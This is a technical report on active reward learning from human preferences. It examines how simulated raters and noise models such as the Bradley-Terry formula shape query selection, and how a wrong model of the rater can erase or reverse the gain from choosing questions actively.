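# Simulated raters and real people in tests of active reward learning

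## How active reward learning is tested on a simulated rater

Active reward learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a person wants from a machine by asking them a few well-chosen questions. It learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives every situation or action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Once a robot has this rule, standard training methods can find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. But few people can write the rule down. For example, it is hard to say how many points a kitchen robot should lose for swinging a knife past someone at arm's length. It is easier to show a person pairs of short clips of behaviour, let them pick the better clip in each pair, and have a program search for a reward function that fits their choices.

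Comparisons are easy to give, but Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each answer carries at most one bit of information, and that asking a person thousands of questions is often impractical. Active methods therefore use an acquisition function to score each candidate question by how useful its answer is likely to be, and ask the one with the highest score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present this as the statistical problem of experimental design on a fixed budget. The natural baseline is the same learner given randomly chosen questions. The active gain is the active method's improvement over that baseline at the same number of answers.

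Most of the published evidence for gains from active reward learning comes from experiments in which a program answers the queries in place of a person. The program computes its answers from a reward function that the experimenters already have. Researchers call it an oracle, a scripted teacher or a synthetic labeller; this report uses "simulated rater" for all three.

### One pass through the loop

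Zhou and Biyik's experiments illustrate the procedure. They start from recordings of simulations in which legged robots run, a robot hand twirls a pen, and a ball moves through a maze. From these recordings they cut segments of 50 time steps and pair them at random to form a pool of 150,000 candidate questions per task. The benchmark's designers specified a reward for every time step, and a segment's return is the sum of its rewards. The learner has no access to these rewards or returns. Its reward model is a small neural network, and it represents its remaining uncertainty with a probability distribution over the network's parameters.

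The learner starts with eight labelled pairs. The program then computes the acquisition function over the pool, takes the best-scoring pair, sends it to be labelled, and updates the distribution with the answer. It repeats these steps, stopping after 60 answers. Throughout the run, the experimenters measure how much probability the reward model gives to the answers on 3,000 held-out pairs. They then repeat the process with questions drawn at random. If the active curve rises faster than the random one, there is an active gain.

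In the written algorithm, the rater appears only in the line that requests a label for a pair. Either a person or a program can supply that label without any change to the rest of the loop. This makes simulated tests convenient, but it also makes it easy for a reader to miss which kind of rater produced a given graph.

The loop in this form goes back to work on robots with much simpler reward models. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, took the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, so that the learner had only the weights to find. Planning the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so they chose one question at a time. After each answer they applied Bayes's rule:

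$$P(\omega \mid Q, q) \propto P(q \mid Q, \omega)\, P(\omega)$$

Here ω is a candidate set of weights, Q is the question and q is the answer. The update shifts probability toward the sets of weights that made the answer more likely. Before the first answer, the learner therefore needs a model of how the rater responds, in the form of a formula for P(q | Q, ω), the probability that a person with weights ω gives answer q to question Q.

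*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a looser version of this test on video games and simulated robots. The agent kept training while the program asked questions, so it supplied new clips as it improved. Three reward models predicted which clip in each candidate pair would be preferred, and the program asked about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. The final score was the true reward that the trained agent earned. This is a stricter test than predicting held-out answers, because a reward model can predict well and still train a poor agent.

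### The formula for an answer

Nearly everyone uses the same theory of the rater. Statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking items from paired comparisons; roboticists speak of a Boltzmann-rational rater. For two segments A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), the probability that the rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

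The rater usually picks the segment with the higher return, and does so more reliably as the gap in return widens. The rationality parameter β sets how quickly reliability grows with the gap. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes a perfect oracle that always picks the better segment. For a return gap of 1, the probability of picking the better segment is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, when β = 1, so the rater errs on more than a quarter of such pairs. When β = 7, the probability is 0.999.

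| Return gap | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 7 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A Boltzmann-rational rater errs most often when the two options are nearly equal and almost never when one is much better. Even at β = 7, the rater gets a third of the closest pairs in the table wrong.

The formula depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. β only multiplies that difference, so doubling every reward while halving β leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. Readers therefore need to know the scale of the rewards to interpret a reported β. Zhou and Biyik normalise the returns before applying their β of 7; on raw returns, the same value could describe a rater who almost never errs or one who answers almost at random.

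### Three arrangements that look alike

A paper that reports "synthetic preferences" may have run any of three rather different experiments.

In a matched simulation, the rater's answers come from the same formula that the learner uses to interpret them. Zhou and Biyik's main experiment is of this kind. They sample each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, update the learner with a simplified version of it, and score held-out pairs by their likelihood under it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, match the rater and learner even more closely. Their robot sometimes tells the rater to concentrate on one feature, such as the distance to a laptop, and from then on the learner interprets the answers as if only that feature counted. The simulated rater's answers depend on that feature alone. Whether a person can ignore the rest of the scene in this way is an empirical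 question, but the simulation assumes they can. Matched simulations date back to at least 2012, when Wilson and co-workers drew their "human" feedback from their own Bayesian model, as Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017.

A matched simulation is a legitimate first check. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explicitly uses it as one, testing each of two theories of the rater on data that the theory correctly describes before turning to data from people. A method that fails this check is unlikely to work elsewhere. But the check cannot show how well a method works when the theory is wrong, because the experimenters made the simulated rater follow the theory.

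Christiano and colleagues tested their system with real contractors and also with a perfect oracle, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The learner assumed a noisy rater, using the Bradley-Terry formula plus a 10% chance of a random answer. This assumption was wrong in the learner's favour, since the oracle was more accurate than the learner supposed. The oracle answered correctly even when two clips were almost equal, a case the formula treats as close to a coin flip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that a learner with the noisy formula can approach error-free behaviour by scaling its rewards up, so it can still fit a perfect oracle's answers quite well.

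The remaining arrangement is the only one in which experimenters deliberately violate the learner's assumptions about the rater. They usually do this by adding faults that the learner's formula has no term for. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) tests both a noiseless rater and one that applies five kinds of fault to every question, including short-sightedness (giving more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning) and plain mistakes. Experimenters can also change the rater's reward instead of its errors. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), which deals with pairs of chatbot replies, takes its answers from a reward model of a different scale from the learner's, because people may behave in more complex ways than the learner's model allows.

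A single study can use several of these arrangements. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, tests a learner that interprets all answers using the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. One of its six simulated raters follows exactly that formula, another is a perfect oracle, and each of the other four has a deliberate quirk. Lee and colleagues report the results for each rater separately. Other papers are less clear about which rater they used. Zhou and Biyik write in one place that they sample labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, with 5–15% of them wrong, but an appendix says the same main experiments use an oracle that picks the segment with the higher summed reward. These two raters can give different answers when the segments' summed rewards are close.

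### What even a perfect oracle shares with the learner

The perfect oracle shares the learner's assumption about what a person is judging, so it is not a neutral rater, even though it adds no noise and cannot copy the learner's noise formula. It adds up the reward along each segment and compares the totals. The learner's model of a rater does the same, with some error at the end. The matched rater also compares totals, and so do most of the raters built to misbehave, which start from the summed reward and then weight it, ignore it or flip the result.

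People may respond to regret rather than return, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes. Regret is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best that was possible from where it began. For example, a clip of a robot that starts beside its goal and dawdles may well have a higher return than a clip of one that starts far off and heads straight for it, but many people would prefer the second clip.

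The standard rewards for Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks subtract points for large torques at the joints. A program that computes returns can count these penalties, but a person watching a video cannot see torque. The researchers therefore removed the penalties, reasoning that a reward that included them could not represent human preferences over clips. In the driving game Enduro, the contractors' answers differed from the oracle's for reasons that had little to do with carelessness. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which the game's score does not do, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm.

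### Why researchers simulate all the same

The obvious reason to use a simulated rater is speed. Christiano's contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average question, which added up to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment. That is tolerable for one experiment, but comparing learning methods takes many runs because the results vary with the random starting point. Zhou and Biyik's main graph covers five methods, each in an active and a random version, on 12 tasks with 12 random seeds and 60 questions per run, for a total of 86,400 answers.

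Organising human raters is harder than paying them. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels take roughly 5 hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. At that rate, 86,400 answers about simple clips that need no expertise would cost around $620. But an active method cannot pick its next question until it has the last answer, so the rater has to wait while the program computes. A person who has been through one version of the experiment also brings that experience to the next. A simulated rater starts from scratch every time, and the experimenters can give two methods the same seeds and data so that only the choice of questions differs. This makes it easier to compare more methods in simulation. Merker and colleagues compared ten there, including random questions, while their study with twelve people had four conditions and left random questions out.

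The most basic reason to use a simulated rater is that experimenters can't score how close a learner has come to what the rater wants unless they know what that is. As Lee and colleagues observe, nobody has access to a person's true reward function, but experimenters write the simulated rater's reward themselves. For one experiment in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) drew 50 random sets of reward weights, had a simulated rater answer from each, and measured by several standards how close the learner came. Some studies with people also use a known reward. Merker and colleagues gave their participants the four objectives of the task (carrying the mug without tilting it, keeping it near the table, and avoiding both the laptop and the person) and scored the learner against a reward built from those assigned objectives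 rather than from the participants' own preferences.

### How the noise level gets its value

Researchers set β for a noisy simulated rater in quite different ways. Ellis and colleagues tune it until about 95% of the simulated answers agree with the true reward. Zhou and Biyik use a value of 7, which makes between 5% and 15% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses β = 20 for the rater but has the learner treat β as unknown and fix it at 1. This mismatch is milder than it looks, because scaling up the reward has the same effect as raising β, so the learner can compensate by learning rewards twenty times as large, provided that nothing limits their size.

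Others start from human error rates. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), a study of learning from crowds, gives each simulated user a random β between 0.1 and 10, slight short-sightedness and up to a 20% chance of flipping the answer. These ranges produce error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12–37% that an earlier study observed in people. By comparison, a rater that agrees with the reward 95% of the time is very accurate. The simulated rater in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* is at the noisy end. When asked the same question twice, it gives the same answer with an average probability of only 0.62, roughly what you would get from a rater who favours one reply three times out of four. The paper compares this to a pool of raters, since a single person would be unlikely to be so inconsistent.

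People's answers alone are not enough to measure their β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can look the same. Measuring β requires questions for which the true reward is known, and the common formula in effect leaves β at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) calibrated β with seven people in a small grid-world, giving them five reward functions to act on and fitting β for each one from their feedback on the other four. The fitted value made little difference when participants compared clips, which they did almost without error. It mattered more when they had to steer through the grid themselves with slippery controls. A study of seven people in a toy world cannot establish a value of β for the field, but it does suggest that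 β depends on the task and the interface as much as on the person.

A simulated rater's error rate also depends on the set of questions. The same β that yields 5% errors on randomly paired segments will yield more on closely matched pairs. Because active selection changes which pairs the rater compares, a rater tuned on a different mix may make more or fewer errors than intended.

### Does the gain hold for people?

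The early evidence doesn't settle how much choosing questions actively improves on asking random ones. Christiano and colleagues tested their system on both people and a perfect oracle, but they compared its chosen questions with random ones using only synthetic labels. Even with those labels, choosing by disagreement made results worse on some tasks. Ellis and colleagues compare their method with an older active method and report no results for random questions, so their simulation shows which of the two active methods is better, but not how much either improves on random questions.

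Zhou and Biyik tested active and random questions with both simulated and real raters. On simulated answers, three of their five learners did significantly better with active questions than with random ones. They then gave the same learners preference labels that others had crowd-sourced from real people, and no active version beat its random counterpart. They suspect that the crowd was the cause, since labels from many annotators may reflect several conflicting sets of preferences, while their method models only one. They may be right, but switching from a program to people also changed how errors arise and what the raters were judging, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference removed the gain.

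## How query selection uses the assumed noise model

An acquisition function must score each question before anyone has answered it. Ideally the score would be the expected value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the trained agent, averaged over the answers the rater might give. In *PEBBLE*, a method for training simulated robots from preferences, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out that this is intractable because it requires averaging over everything the retrained agent might do. A related score for classifiers estimates how much each possible label would lower the model's error. It requires the true probability of each label, which is unknown, so Roy and McCallum used the model's own predictions instead in 2001, according to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026).

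Researchers therefore use scores that take less computation, mainly ensemble disagreement, predictive entropy and information gain. All three start from the learner's prediction of the answer, which it makes by estimating the return of each segment and putting the difference through the Bradley-Terry formula. The assumed noise model thus affects which questions the learner selects as well as what it infers from the answers.

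### Ensemble disagreement

This score needs several reward models trained on roughly the same answers. Christiano and colleagues gave each model its own random sample of the comparisons collected so far, drawn with replacement, so that each model got some comparisons twice and missed others. For a candidate pair, model i predicts a return gap, and the formula turns the gap into a probability pᵢ that the rater prefers the first segment. The score is the variance of these probabilities across the K models:

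$$\text{disagreement}(Q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The noise model converts each predicted gap into a probability. Suppose one reward model predicts a gap of 5 and another a gap of 10. At β = 1 their probabilities are 0.993 and 0.99995, so the score is almost zero because both models predict the same answer. If the predicted gaps are instead +0.1 and −0.1, the models disagree about which segment is better, but their probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, so the score is again close to zero. At β = 50 the same two gaps would give 0.993 and 0.007, and the pair would score near the maximum. A pair therefore scores highly when the reward models predict different answers and, under the noise model, the rater is reliable on that pair.

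A constant rate of careless answers, such as the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, does not change how the program ranks questions. If the program applies that rate to its predictions, every probability p becomes 0.9p + 0.05, which shrinks every variance by 19%. Noise changes this ranking only if some questions have more of it than others, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Predictive entropy

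Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, it is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely (p = 0.5) and 0 when the answer is certain. Lee, Smith and Abbeel's program draws a large batch of pairs and keeps those with the highest entropy. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues compute the entropy from a single reward model.

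With a single reward model, the value of β does not affect the ranking of pairs by entropy, because a smaller predicted reward gap always gives a higher entropy. The program therefore picks the pairs that its reward model rates most nearly equal. Under the learner's formula, the rater's answers on these pairs are the closest to 50/50.

An answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. The learner may not know what the rater wants, in which case the answer will help. Or it may already know that the rater finds the two clips about equally good, in which case the answer is mostly noise. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain that statisticians developed entropy sampling for problems with the same amount of noise in every measurement, where the noise adds a constant to every score and can be ignored. In preference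 questions, the noise depends on the gap in value between the two clips, so ignoring it distorts the ranking of questions. Entropy sampling did poorly when they placed a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes. On data without noise, it was equivalent to information gain.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measures the difference for image classification, using images for which the experimenters knew the exact probability of each label. With the same labelling budget, choosing images by the uncertainty that a label could remove improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy. The ratio may not be the same for preferences, but the cause of the difference applies to both.

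Even so, entropy sampling can work well with simulated raters. On B-Pref's four-legged walking task, both entropy and ensemble disagreement beat uniformly random questions. One of the benchmark's raters labels close pairs as equally good. The two uncertainty-based methods got more of these "equal" labels than the other methods did, but still trained better agents. One likely reason is that four of the benchmark's six raters, including this one, do not become less accurate as a pair's returns get closer. Close pairs harm an active method much less with such raters than with a Boltzmann-rational one.

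### Information gain

Information gain is the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. Computed directly, it requires a trial update of the learner for every candidate question and every possible answer. For Zhou and Biyik's pool of 150,000 pairs, that would be 300,000 updates before each question. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by rearranging the quantity so that it involves only the entropy of answers:

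$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid Q, \omega)\big]$$

The first term is the predictive entropy, calculated from the learner's average prediction over all the reward functions it considers possible. The second is the expected answer entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if the learner knew the reward function, averaged over the same possibilities. Subtracting the second term removes the unpredictability that learning cannot reduce.

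Bıyık and colleagues estimate both terms by sampling. They draw 100 sets of reward weights from the learner's current distribution. For each candidate question, the answer formula gives one probability per set of weights. The first term is the entropy of the average probability, and the second is the average of the entropies calculated from each probability separately. The program repeats this for 500,000 candidate questions and asks the one with the largest difference between the two terms.

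Bıyık and colleagues call the second term the human's uncertainty, but they calculate it from the noise model rather than measuring how unsure a person is. Once ω is fixed, the segments' returns are fixed too, so only the noise formula can make the answer uncertain. For a perfect oracle, the second term is zero except at exact ties, and information gain reduces to predictive entropy. At β = 0, the second term is one bit for every question, so every question has zero information gain. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of the human limits the method.

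The first term also depends on the formula. In the derivation in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), the program averages over hypothetical answers drawn from the learner's own predictions. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) therefore calls the result a *potential* gain according to the learner's simulator of answers, not the gain from an actual answer.

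### Two questions about a robot

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug across a desk, and the learner has narrowed the reward function down to two equally likely hypotheses. Either the rater mainly wants speed, or the rater mainly wants the mug kept away from the laptop. Question A compares a fast clip that passes close to the laptop with a slow one that stays away from it. The fast clip's return is higher by 2 under the first hypothesis and lower by 2 under the second. Question B is a milder version of the same choice, with differences in return of +0.5 and −0.5.

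At β = 1, a rater who wants speed picks the fast clip in question A with probability 0.88, and a rater who wants distance picks it with probability 0.12. The average is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The answer entropy is h(0.88) = 0.53 bits under either hypothesis, and subtracting it gives an information gain of 0.47 bits. In question B, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. The predictive entropy is again 1 bit, but the answer entropy is 0.96 bits, so the information gain is only 0.04 bits.

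| Score at β = 1 | Question A | Question B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy from one reward model | 0.53 | 0.96 | B |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 | tie |
| Ensemble disagreement (variance) | 0.145 | 0.015 | A |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.47 | 0.04 | A |

The first row gives the entropy scores when the learner has settled on one of the two hypotheses. Question B scores higher, although its answer is nearly useless. If the learner averages over both hypotheses instead, the two questions tie on entropy. The scores for disagreement and information gain are both about ten times higher for A.

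Disagreement and information gain agree here because, when the models' predictions are fairly close together, information gain is approximately their variance divided by 2 ln 2 · p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction. For question B this gives 0.043 bits, against an exact value of 0.044. The variance score is close to information gain, although it gives less weight to questions with a lopsided average prediction. Christiano and colleagues called the score a crude approximation, but its main weakness is probably that a few neural networks represent the learner's uncertainty poorly.

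### Why the scores are right in a matched simulation

The program predicts that question A will yield 0.47 bits, and in a matched simulation the average gain equals that prediction. Suppose the rater wants speed. With probability 0.88 the rater picks the fast clip, and the learner's probability for the correct hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.88, a gain of 0.82 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 0.88/0.5). With probability 0.12 the rater picks the slow clip, and the learner's probability for the correct hypothesis falls to 0.12, a loss of 2.07 bits. The average gain is 0.88 × 0.82 − 0.12 × 2.07, or 0.47 bits.

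The forecast is correct only if the learner's estimate of the rater's reliability matches the actual reliability, as it does here at 0.88. For the forecasts to hold across a whole experiment, the experimenters must also draw the rater's reward function from the same distribution that the learner starts with. When both conditions hold, the learner's ranking of questions is trustworthy, and an active method has the best possible information about the rater.

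Even if the program ranks single questions correctly, it may not find the best sequence, because it picks each question without planning the later ones. Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that such a greedy sequence gathers nearly as much information as the best possible one if it is allowed to run somewhat longer. Ellis and colleagues, a group that includes Bıyık, later wrote that choosing by information gain has no known theoretical guarantee, citing another paper from Bıyık's group. The strength of the guarantee is therefore doubtful, even in a matched simulation.

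Ellis and colleagues raise the more practical objection that information gain counts every bit about the reward parameters equally, whether or not it affects what the robot does. The learner may ask as many questions about a parameter that matters only in a few rare situations as about one that affects every decision. They propose scoring a question by how closely the remaining candidate reward functions would agree on behaviour, for example on how to rank a set of clips. This changes what the learner tries to find out, but their formula also uses the assumed answer probabilities.

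### How known noise can enlarge the gain

Noise makes every answer less informative, but choosing questions carefully can still help, as the mug example shows. Suppose half the pool is questions like A and half is questions like B. An active learner always asks A, while a random one gets the average value of the two. The table gives the value of the first question when the rater and the learner use the same β.

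| β of both rater and learner | A (bits) | B (bits) | Random question (bits) | Active ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| infinite (perfect oracle) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

With a perfect oracle, either question resolves the uncertainty, so choosing between them gains nothing. As the noise grows, both questions become less informative, but B does so much faster, and the active learner's relative advantage rises to almost twofold. At β = 0.1, the learner needs many answers to benefit from that advantage, since even the better question yields less than a hundredth of a bit.

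A real pool also contains many questions on which all the plausible reward functions agree, so an active learner can gain by avoiding them even when answers have no noise. The table shows only the gain from knowing which answers will be unreliable. The learner has this knowledge in a matched simulation because the simulated rater follows the noise model the learner assumes.

Houlsby and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They compared information gain with random selection and seven other methods, on classification tasks and on three sets of preference questions. They derived the preference questions from numerical data, so those answers also came from a computation. Information gain clearly beat random selection on both kinds of task, and on average every other method needed more data to reach the same classification accuracy. It sometimes did badly on the first few questions, which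 they attributed to the model overfitting when it has little data. They suggested picking those questions at random.

### A simulation with nearly matched noise

Park and Collins (2026) provide a more demanding test in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which concerns robots that assist a person's movement, such as exoskeletons. To answer each question, the wearer must try a new controller setting and compare it with the previous one, which Park and Collins estimate would take about two minutes. The learner must learn both what each setting does to the wearer (the forward problem) and which of the results the wearer values (the inverse problem). All of their raters so far are simulated.

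Each of the 30 simulated people consists of two randomly generated smooth functions. One turns controller settings into outcomes (eight in the standard version), and the other turns outcomes into a reward between 0 and 1. To answer a question, the program adds separate Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each option's reward and picks the option with the higher total. The simulation also includes small errors in applying each setting and measuring its outcomes.

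The learner uses the logistic curve instead, and estimates its steepness from the answers. This is therefore not strictly a matched simulation, but it comes close. With Gaussian noise, the simulated person chooses the worse option 24%, 7.9% and 0.23% of the time at reward gaps of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. A logistic curve with β = 60 would give 23%, 8.3% and 0.8%. The formula that scores candidate questions also includes the standard deviation of the simulator's reward noise, which a real person could not provide.

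Park and Collins compared random questions with two active methods. The first, mutual information, is the information gain described above, calculated at the outcome the learner predicts for each setting. The second, their own boundary lookahead, uses a group of settings for which the learner is unsure whether the person would prefer them to the current one. For each candidate question, the program simulates the effect of an answer on both of the learner's models and estimates how much uncertainty would remain across the group. It asks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty.

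They measured how many questions each method needed before the learner mispredicted only 10% of held-out comparisons.

| Method | Questions to reach 10% error | Saving over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | – |
| Mutual information | 563 | 41% |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 57% |

These totals depend heavily on how hard the test comparisons are. The test set was split equally among comparisons with four sizes of reward gap, the smallest being 0.02. When Park and Collins kept only comparisons with a gap of at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 questions. Mutual information did worse than random questions on the comparisons with the largest gaps.

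It also lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, the learner has little data about large regions. The candidate reward functions disagree there only because they extrapolate differently, and selecting by mutual information keeps producing questions about those regions. This resembles Ellis and colleagues' complaint about wasted bits. The learner's noise model was nearly right throughout, so an active method can need more questions than random selection even when its assumptions about noise are good.

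Park and Collins's learner assumes the same family of smooth reward functions that generated the simulated people. To check whether it depends on this match, they also tried three other families. After 1,000 questions chosen by boundary lookahead, the error was between 6.4% and 7.7%, compared with 6.9% for the original family. These results support the learner's robustness, but Park and Collins report no random-question results for the other families, so it is unclear whether the active gain stays the same size.

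Park and Collins's test of noise bears most directly on simulated raters. With noise, all the methods needed more questions, but the active methods saved a larger proportion of them. Some of these counts are extrapolations, because they stopped each run at 1,000 questions and extended the learning curve of any run that had not reached 10% error. The direction of the result still agrees with the mug example, and they give the same explanation, that mutual information separates uncertainty that an answer can reduce from noise that it cannot.

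Noise alone does not remove the gain from active query selection, and it can increase that gain when the learner models the noise well. Noise in people's answers is therefore a poor explanation by itself for why Zhou and Biyik found no gain on crowd-sourced answers. A more plausible cause is that the learner's model did not match how the crowd answered.

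## What a wrong model of the rater does to active selection

Misspecification is a difference between how people produce their answers and how the learner assumes they do. It can mislead any learner, because the learner uses its model of the rater to interpret every answer. The risk is greater for an active learner because it also uses that model to choose the questions. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) calls this a double impact.

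### An overconfident learner

The example of the robot with the mug shows both effects. The learner has still not determined whether the rater wants speed or wants the mug kept away from the laptop. The returns of the two clips differ by 2 in question A and by 0.5 in question B. The rater still answers with β = 1, but the learner now assumes β = 10.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the learner forecasts, assuming β = 10 (bits) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
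| Gain available to a learner that assumes β = 1 (bits) | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Chance that the rater picks the worse clip | 12% | 38% |
| Odds for the wrong hypothesis after such an answer | 485 million to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| Average change the overconfident learner really gets (bits) | −2.4 | −1.7 |

The learner still ranks A first, but A's lead over B has shrunk from a factor of eleven to 6%, so small differences can now change which question it asks. Suppose earlier answers have moved the learner to 70:30 on speed against the laptop, while another trade-off, with a return gap as small as B's, stands at 50:50. At β = 10, another question like A scores 0.88 bits and the one like B scores 0.94, so the overconfident learner asks the second. At the correct β, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.04, so the question it asks has an expected yield of about a tenth as much information as the one it passed over.

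The overconfident learner then updates too far on the answer. The rater picks the worse clip in question B 38% of the time, and each such answer should shift the odds to only 1.6 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. The learner shifts them to 148 to 1. On average, it loses 1.7 bits on a question where it predicted a gain of 0.94 bits.

By this measure question A does even more damage, although the rater answers it correctly more often. Scores in bits penalise confident mistakes very heavily, and a mistake on A leaves the learner almost certain of something false. If the robot instead acts on the hypothesis it finds most probable after one answer, it will be right 88% of the time with A and 62% of the time with B. How harmful a wrong rater model appears therefore depends greatly on how the experimenters score the result.

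Overconfidence also makes the learner stop asking about a subject too early. After one answer to B, it gives the favoured hypothesis a probability of 0.993 and scores a follow-up with question A at 0.06 bits. A learner with the correct β would score the same follow-up at 0.45 bits. The overconfident learner asks about something else instead, so if the first answer was a mistake, it goes uncorrected. A learner that asks random questions also updates too strongly on each answer, but it will return to the subject by chance.

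These figures hold only if the learner cannot cancel out the wrong β by rescaling its rewards.

### Too much trust costs more than too little

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* uses weights of fixed length, so a wrong β has its full effect. The paper compares learners that assume β = 1 with learners given the simulated rater's real β. Overestimating β made the learned behaviour clearly worse, while underestimating it did little harm.

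The paper gives a mathematical reason. If the rater never errs, the true reward is a best fit to the answers whatever β the learner assumes. If the rater makes a mistake, the probability the learner assigns to the mistaken answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the mug example, a learner that assumed β = 0.1 would still prefer question A to question B by a wide margin, but an answer to A would move its odds to only 1.2 to 1. It would need many more answers than a learner that assumed the right β, but a single mistake could not mislead it badly. The paper advises anyone without a good estimate of β to guess low.

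One of its experiments separates the two uses of β. The learner could request a demonstration, a comparison, or a signal to stop the robot partway through a run. The simulated rater was poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1), good at comparisons (β = 10) and in between at stopping the robot (β = 1). Each of four active learners used either the correct values or a default of 1 to choose what to request, and either the correct values or the default to interpret the response. Correct values mattered especially for choosing in this case, because they led the learner to request comparisons, and interpreting those with a β of 1 was a harmless underestimate. When the default was too high for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable kind, the values used for interpretation had a large effect. Which use of β matters more therefore depends on the case. The experiment also concerns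 the choice between kinds of feedback, which is a coarser decision than which pair of clips to show.

Designers often have to fix the noise level before they know how reliable the person will be. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which describes a way to tailor vibration feedback to a user, scores candidate questions with one fixed noise level because the user's confidence in the next answer can't be known in advance. Merker and colleagues set a separate β for each feature before every question. If a person told to concentrate on one feature keeps considering the others, the learner will attribute the choice to the wrong feature.

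### When the error is more than a wrong β

People also err in ways that no value of β describes. They may give too much weight to the near future or overestimate the chance of a good outcome. Three studies from Anca Dragan's group at Berkeley examine how such errors affect reward inference. All three use demonstrations, in which the learner infers the reward from a person's actions. None tests question selection, so the results apply to how a learner interprets its data and only indirectly to the active gain.

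The most pessimistic study is *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). It simulated people with several kinds of bias in small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions. One learner knew the bias, and another treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. In some cases, the Boltzmann learner did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they consider. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the person hardly values the larger reward.

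Chan and colleagues also found that a learner can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, provided it models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, so watching the driver removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, which removed about half of it. Noise can help in the same way. A perfect oracle reveals only which of two options is better, while the error rate of a Boltzmann-rational rater also reveals by how much, if the learner sees enough choices. In a matched simulation, the learner gets this extra information because it assumes the correct error curve.

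Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that in the worst case a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a very wrong reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they constructed a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. The construction is artificial because this person deviates from the model only at the exact actions the learner recorded. Hong and colleagues also proved that, under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfy, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person.

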